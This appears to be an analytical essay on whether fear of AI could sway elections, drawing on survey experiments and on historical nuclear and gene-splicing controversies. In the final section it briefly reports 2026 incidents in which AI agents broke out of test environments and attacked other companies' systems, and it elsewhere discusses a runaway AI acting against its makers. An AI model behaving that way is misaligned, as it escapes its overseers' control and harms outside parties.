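Research on AI and politics has mostly measured opinions rather than votes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who read no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to act on AI and automation.

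The researchers gave other participants an invented political statement, chosen at random, about how automation and AI would affect the economy. A pessimistic statement raised support for action by politicians by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

Changing people's opinions didn't make them more active. Participants could support one of three petitions, and those who had read an optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign any of them. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had avoided the subject. But their main estimate of the drop doesn't cover the pessimistic statement, so it is weaker evidence about candidates who only warn of harm. By the fall of 2026, American candidates had also begun to campaign on the subject by attacking data centers.

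The petitions also show that survey answers can be a poor guide to what people do. Almost 43 percent of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3 percent signed on the petition website, which took just a couple of clicks.

Other experiments suggest that people react differently when they see what AI can do in their own work. In a 2025 study that Battiston and colleagues describe, workers watched videos of AI performing the main task of their occupation. This affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who used it became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they didn't feel that their jobs were at greater risk and became more positive about the technology.

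The evidence closest to an election comes from a 2024 study by Borwein and colleagues, in which offshoring increased support for candidates who promised to protect workers, but technological changes such as automation and AI did not have the same effect. This fits Zhang's results and suggests that politicians may win votes more easily by blaming offshoring than by blaming technology.

There doesn't yet seem to be a published study linking exposure to AI at work with how people voted in 2026. Researchers could do one by adapting the robot studies, because AI threatens some jobs much more than others. For example, they could compare how votes changed in counties with many customer service workers and in counties with many plumbers.

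Researchers couldn't use the same method to measure how fear of losing control of AI affects elections. The method only works when some places face much more of the danger than others, and a runaway AI system would threaten customer service workers and plumbers about equally. Researchers would have to compare people by how afraid they said they were, which wouldn't show whether the fear or the choice of party came first.

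## Have earlier fears of technological catastrophe changed elections?

Fear of nuclear technology has decided several referendums and probably helped bring down a German state government, but there is little evidence that it has ever decided a national election. Nuclear fear resembles the fear of losing control of AI more than the fear of automation does, because most people who worried about nuclear war or a meltdown had not yet been harmed.

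### The "Daisy" advertisement

On September 7, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran a one-minute ad during a film on NBC. A small girl counts as she pulls the petals off a daisy, then a man's voice counts down from ten and a nuclear bomb explodes. "These are the stakes," Johnson says. The ad doesn't name the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, but many viewers would have thought of him because he had voted against a treaty limiting nuclear tests and had suggested using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

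Johnson's campaign paid to show the ad only once, but ABC and CBS replayed all of it on their evening news, according to the Museum of the Moving Image's *1964 Johnson VS. Goldwater*. Johnson's aide Bill Moyers wrote in a memo that the aim was to stop Goldwater from "building a moderate image".

Johnson won in a landslide, and people often give the ad some of the credit, but Greenspan concludes in an article for History.com that Johnson almost certainly would have won anyway. Campaigns & Elections' *Daisy Petals and Mushroom Clouds* reports that a Gallup poll in July had put him ahead by 77 to 18 percent.

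Johnson's support fell after the ad. Campbell (2001), in *When Have Presidential Campaigns Decided Election Outcomes?*, compared polls from just after the party conventions with the results of 14 elections. Johnson's share of the two-party vote fell from 69.1 percent in the polls to 61.3 percent in the election. Of the people who made up their minds after the conventions, when the ad ran, 50.7 percent chose Goldwater.

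He might have fallen further without it. A rough check is to compare him with the other candidates in Campbell's data who had more than 60 percent after the conventions.

| Candidate | After the conventions | Election result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 1964 | 69.1% | 61.3% | −7.8 points |
| Richard Nixon, 1972 | 68.1% | 61.8% | −6.3 points |
| Bill Clinton, 1996 | 61.8% | 54.7% | −7.1 points |

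Nixon and Clinton lost about as much support as Johnson did, and neither ran an ad like "Daisy". Three campaigns are too few to prove much, but if the ad had won over millions of people, Johnson should have kept more of his lead than Nixon and Clinton kept of theirs.

Fear of nuclear war may have mattered more than the ad itself. *Vietnam and the 1964 Election* (Lerner, 1995) cites an October poll in which 44 percent of Americans thought the chance of nuclear war would increase under Goldwater, while 8 percent thought it would increase under Johnson. After the election, 82 percent of voters said world peace had greatly influenced their decision.

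That 82 percent probably overstates the fear's effect, because people readily agree that peace matters when a pollster brings it up. In RePass's study of the same election, people rarely mentioned nuclear weapons when they named problems themselves. The comparison is imperfect, though, because "world peace" is a broader subject and would have included Vietnam.

The 44 and 8 percent figures are more useful because they show that voters saw a large difference between the candidates. Voters had to decide which man they trusted with weapons that already existed, and they didn't need to understand how the weapons worked. A candidate in 2028 could similarly present an opponent as reckless with AI. That ad would be harder to make, since a president can order a nuclear strike but doesn't run the companies that train AI systems.

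### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support this "freeze" without knowing much about missiles, and it didn't require either country to disarm first.

Campaigners put the nuclear freeze directly to voters. In November 1980, it won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. On the same day, Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear buildup, narrowly carried the state. Many people must have seen no contradiction in voting for both, or cared more about other issues when choosing a president.

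The nuclear freeze movement grew quickly after Reagan took office. About a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982, and that fall the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it, a far larger share than could vote in the local contests over data centers in 2026.

The freeze won in nine of the ten states, losing only in Arizona. Wisconsin approved it with about 76 percent of the vote and California with about 52 percent, after Reagan went there to argue that it would expose the country to "nuclear blackmail". In national polls the following year, support was typically around 70 percent.

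The state measures were advisory, so they couldn't stop the government from building missiles. In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it approved money for a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate didn't pass the resolution.

In 1984, all the major candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination supported the nuclear freeze, and the party put it in its platform. Reagan still won 49 states. In Campbell's figures, his support rose from 57.9 percent after the conventions to 59.2 percent on election day, so Democrats gained nothing overall during the fall campaign.

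Many supporters of the freeze must have voted for Reagan. The smallest possible overlap between two groups of voters is

overlap = share supporting the freeze + share voting for Reagan − 100 percent.

If 70 percent of voters in 1984 supported the nuclear freeze and 59 percent chose Reagan, then at least 29 percent did both (70 + 59 − 100 = 29). They would have made up about half of Reagan's voters. This assumes that voters felt much as the public had in polls a year earlier, but even if support had slipped to 60 percent, at least 19 percent of voters would have done both.

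The economy was growing strongly in 1984, which gave these people a good reason to vote for Reagan. He had also made it harder to tell the parties apart on the danger of nuclear war. He began saying in 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in January 1984 he called for talks with the Soviet Union. His supporters argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. This objection was effective because Americans, according to polls, wanted a freeze but not one that left the Soviet Union ahead.

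Meyer (1990), in *A Winter of Discontent*, attributes the rise of the nuclear freeze movement partly to changes in nuclear policy that gave its organizers an opportunity, and examines how they dealt with American political institutions. Those institutions absorbed much of the movement's energy. Members of Congress turned its demand into a nonbinding resolution, Democrats made it one of many promises in their platform, and Reagan adopted some of the movement's language. Once leaders in both parties said they wanted arms control, activists had a harder time persuading people that the government wasn't listening.

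These fears may still have changed policy. Although the freeze movement seems to have shifted hardly any votes, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later said the White House had seen it as "a serious partisan political threat" that could affect the 1984 election. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The publisher of *Freeze!*, a history by Maar, even credits the movement with helping to create the conditions that ended the Cold War. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, because Gorbachev came to power in 1985 with his own reasons for wanting to cut military spending.

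### Labour's disarmament manifesto

Before the general election of June 1983, Britain's Labour Party promised to cancel the Trident missile program, refuse to host American cruise missiles and adopt a non-nuclear defense policy within one parliament. It won 27.6 percent of the vote, its lowest share since 1918.

The manifesto probably cost Labour some votes, but the party had many other problems. Several of its leading politicians had left in 1981 to form a new party, which won votes in an alliance with the Liberals. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had become more popular after Britain's victory in the Falklands War, and many voters didn't see Labour's leader, Michael Foot, as a future prime minister. James Callaghan, a former Labour prime minister, criticized the party's disarmament policy during the campaign.

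Many Britons feared nuclear war and opposed the cruise missiles, but far fewer wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own. Labour lost again with a similar policy in 1987 and dropped it two years later.

The American nuclear freeze proposal was much more popular, largely because it applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union. A candidate who wants to pause AI development in only one country would face the same difficulty as Labour. Voters who fear losing control of AI could still be persuaded by Trump's warnings about China, just as people who feared nuclear war could reject disarmament.

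### Referendums on nuclear power

Nuclear power was a more manageable issue for voters than nuclear weapons, because a government can close its own reactors without another country's agreement.

| Vote | Recent major accident | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | None | Start up a finished plant at Zwentendorf | 50.5% against |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Choose one of three plans for giving up nuclear power | 38.7% for the fastest plan |
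| Maine, September 1980 | Three Mile Island | Close the state's only nuclear plant | About 59% against |
| Switzerland, September 1984 | Three Mile Island | Build no more nuclear plants | 55% against |
| Italy, November 1987 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Repeal three laws that supported nuclear power | 72–81% for |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Chernobyl | Stop approving new plants for ten years | 54.5% for |

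The closest result was in Austria, where voters rejected the plant by 30,068 votes out of nearly 3.2 million, and it never operated. Their objections can't have come from a famous accident, because the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened five months later.

Some of the Austrians who voted against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's nuclear plant may not have been voting on nuclear power at all. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He lost but stayed in office, and the following May his Social Democrats won just over half of the vote in the general election, slightly more than in the previous election.

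Nuclear power was a leading issue in Sweden's 1976 election, when Thorbjörn Fälldin's Centre Party campaigned against it and the Social Democrats lost power after four decades. The issue may have decided the close election, though taxes and a general wish for change also mattered. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Social Democrats agreed to a referendum, which kept nuclear power from dominating the 1979 election.

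Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power offered no option to keep it permanently. Voters could choose to close all reactors within ten years or choose one of two slower plans, both of which let Sweden finish the reactors it was building. The slower plans together got 58 percent of the vote. Sweden doubled its reactors from six to twelve over the next five years and still uses nuclear power, so either side can count the vote as a victory.

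Italians voted after Chernobyl, and the margins were much larger. The ballot questions were technical, such as whether the central government could choose a site for a plant if local authorities didn't agree. But voters saw them as a referendum on nuclear power, and Italy closed its plants.

Switzerland voted on nuclear power before and after Chernobyl, so its votes are a useful test of how much the accident mattered. In 1990, a majority approved a ten-year halt. On the same day, 53 percent of voters rejected a plan to give up nuclear power altogether, close to the 55 percent who had rejected a ban on new plants in 1984. Chernobyl may have helped the halt pass, but it probably also helped that the proposal was milder than the 1984 ban.

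The frightened side can lose a direct vote, as results in Maine and Switzerland show. In April 1962, near the most dangerous point of the Cold War, Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons by 65 to 35 percent.

### The German Greens and Fukushima

The German Greens grew partly out of protests against nuclear plants. One of the best known was at Wyhl, in the state of Baden-Württemberg, where thousands of people occupied a building site in 1975 and the plant never opened. Germany's voting system generally gives seats in the national parliament to parties that win at least 5 percent of the vote, and the Greens won 5.6 percent in 1983.

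The West German Greens rose to 8.3 percent of the vote in 1987, the first national election after Chernobyl. By one estimate, the accident raised their share in constituencies near nuclear plants by about 0.9 points. But their success also seems to have helped their opponents, the Christian Democrats, who did an estimated 1.3 to 1.5 points better at the next federal election after the Greens entered a state parliament.

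On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in Japan caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, measured how Germans reacted. They used a survey that interviews the same people every year. Of the 10,089 people who took part in both 2010 and 2011, about half had their 2011 interview before the accident and half had it afterward. In its simplest form, the comparison is

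effect = change since 2010 among people interviewed after the accident − change since 2010 among people interviewed before it.

This is much better than comparing two separate polls, because people didn't choose their interview date according to how they felt about Fukushima. The share who were "very concerned" about environmental protection rose by 6 to 7 percentage points, from a little under 30 percent. Concern about jobs, health, crime and the economy didn't change significantly, so people hadn't simply become more worried in general. Support for the Greens rose by 1.7 percentage points.

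The question was about the environment, not nuclear power, so it may have missed some of the fear. Even so, support for a party that had opposed nuclear power for decades rose by only about a quarter as much as concern did, although a real disaster was on television every night.

Sixteen days after the accident began, Baden-Württemberg held a state election. The Greens doubled their vote share to 24.2 percent and formed a government with the Social Democrats, ending 58 years of Christian Democratic rule. The Greens' leader, Winfried Kretschmann, became the first Green premier of any German state. *Green governments* (Potrafke and Wüthrich, 2020) treats the change of government as an unexpected result of the disaster.

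That may well be right, because the election was close. The Greens and Social Democrats together won 47.3 percent, while the governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats won 44.3 percent. If Fukushima moved 1.7 percent of voters from the governing parties to the Greens, it changed the gap by twice that, or 3.4 points, slightly more than the final margin of 3 points.

But the 1.7 points measure party leanings across Germany, not votes in one state. Voters who switched from the Social Democrats to the Greens wouldn't have changed which side won. The effect may have been larger in Baden-Württemberg, which had four reactors and a premier, Stefan Mappus, who prominently supported nuclear power. But Mappus was also in trouble over an unpopular railway project in Stuttgart, which had lifted the Greens in the polls well before Fukushima. The accident probably wouldn't have brought down an otherwise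 popular government.

Chancellor Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only the previous fall. Three days after the accident began, her government temporarily shut down the oldest ones, and on May 30 it announced that Germany would give up nuclear power by 2022. After the announcement, the share of people who were very concerned about the environment fell by 8 to 9 points, reversing the earlier increase. Support for the governing parties rose by 1.7 points.

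Concern may have faded partly because newspapers covered Fukushima less. But Goebel and colleagues found that coverage of Chernobyl had dropped off just as quickly in 1986, and West Germans were still more concerned three years later than they had been before that accident. Concern didn't return to normal in Switzerland in 2011 either. Merkel's decision therefore seems to have calmed people, though it can't explain the whole decline, which had already started about six weeks after Fukushima.

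*Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) reports that 72 percent of Germans found Merkel's change of nuclear policy unconvincing in May 2011. About 60 percent of Christian Democratic supporters found it convincing, compared with roughly 12 percent of opposition supporters.

Merkel's own supporters had turned against nuclear power more sharply than anyone else, so she risked losing them. Meyer and Schoen concluded that her reversal won no new voters but stopped existing ones from leaving, mostly because the parties no longer disagreed about nuclear power. Their estimate assumes that, without the reversal, voters would have continued to see her party as they had in 2010. Still, the Greens did fall from 10.7 percent in the 2009 national election to 8.4 percent in 2013, even though the country had come to share their view of nuclear power.

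In Japan, the accident helped opponents of nuclear power even less. In the December 2012 national election, the Liberal Democratic Party, which had built up the country's nuclear industry, won 294 of 480 seats, while a new party that promised to end nuclear power won nine. Many Japanese people wanted fewer reactors, but they were also angry with the incumbent government and worried about the economy.

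### Gene splicing in Cambridge

The earlier fear most like that of losing control of AI arose in Cambridge, Massachusetts, without any accident. By the mid-1970s, scientists could join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Harvard wanted to use it in a laboratory in the middle of the city, and some biologists warned that an altered microbe might escape and spread.

Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years, called a public hearing in June 1976. He warned in a press release that scientists might make something that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and the same warning could be made about AI today.

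Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a 1976 hearing on recombinant DNA research by asking the scientists to spell out their abbreviations. "Most of us in this room, including myself, are laypeople," he told them, in a recording transcribed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Town-gown relations*, people feared "modern-day Dr. Frankensteins". In July, the city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up a panel of residents to study them.

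The panel recommended letting the research go ahead under rules stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977, the council agreed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed. The council then approved the new rules unanimously, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even the mayor supported them. Among other things, the rules required laboratories to write a manual of all their safety procedures. California and New York now ask something similar of the companies that build the most powerful AI.

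Cambridge Day (2026) calls the Cambridge ordinance the first local law in the country to regulate genetic experiments and says it led to the city's biotechnology boom. The rules may have helped because companies knew what to expect, but companies also had obvious reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT. The feared microbe never appeared, and the subject gradually stopped drawing crowds to council meetings.

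This episode shows that fear of something escaping control can lead to binding rules within months, before anything has gone wrong. It is weak evidence about elections, because only Cambridge's councillors voted on the research. The problem was also much smaller than controlling AI, since the city could inspect the few laboratories within its borders and the scientists had already begun to regulate themselves.

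### What helped these fears reach the ballot

Four things recur in these cases: a disaster people had seen, a facility near their homes, a party known for opposing the danger, and a chance to vote directly on the issue.

| Case | Visible disaster | Local facility | Party that owned the issue | Direct vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Austria, 1978 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
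| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | Yes, Hiroshima | Mostly no | No | Yes |
| Italy, 1987 | Yes, Chernobyl | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2011 | Yes, Fukushima | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control of AI, 2026 | No | Only indirectly | No | No |

None of the four factors was present in every case, and they don't guarantee success. Japan in 2012 had the Fukushima disaster, the reactors and a party that wanted to close them, but that party lost. Most of these cases are also well known because the fear had political consequences, so they make it look easier than it usually is for a fear to become an election issue.

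**A direct vote** seems to have mattered most. Supporters of the freeze won almost everywhere it was on the ballot by itself, then lost badly when voters had to choose a president. Austrians could stop a reactor without voting out a chancellor they liked. Americans have no national referendums, but many states allow ballot measures, and the freeze campaign shows that these can cover issues a state has no power to decide. A state could hold an advisory vote on whether governments should ban superintelligence. Going by the polls, it would probably pass. It would also measure public opinion on superintelligence much better than a vote about a data center, though it wouldn't show how many people would choose a senator based on that issue.

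Germans who feared a nuclear meltdown in 2011 could vote for the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for thirty years, without having to work out which candidate was more worried about it. No American party has that reputation on losing control of AI, and a new one would struggle to win seats without proportional voting. Even if Democrats earned that reputation, Republicans could change their policy before it lost them many votes, as Merkel did on nuclear power, and would only have to convince their own supporters.

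**A local facility** made the danger tangible in Zwentendorf and Cambridge, and stopping it made the neighbors safer. Data centers are AI's closest equivalent to a reactor, and people can vote against one. But rejecting a data center doesn't protect a town from a runaway AI system, so fear of the building is mostly separate from fear of the technology, whereas the two were almost the same for a nuclear plant.

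The comparison is weakest because loss of control of AI has had no **visible disaster** like Hiroshima or Chernobyl. Voters on the nuclear freeze knew what a nuclear bomb does to a city, and Italians had been told not to eat fresh vegetables after Chernobyl. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, worried experts but gave the public little to see, so voters still have to rely on films to picture people losing control of AI.

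That could change after a single bad accident. Germans reacted to Fukushima from more than 5,000 miles away, largely because they thought a similar accident could happen at home. In a poll three days after the accident began, 70 percent said it could. An AI accident might worry distant voters even more, because people all over the world use the same few systems.

People might not agree on what had happened in an AI accident, whereas nobody doubted that the reactors at Fukushima had melted down. The company might blame a hacker or a careless customer, and investigators might need months to find out whether the system had really acted against its makers' intentions. Baden-Württemberg voted sixteen days after the Fukushima accident began, and an election that soon after an AI accident could take place before investigators had an answer.
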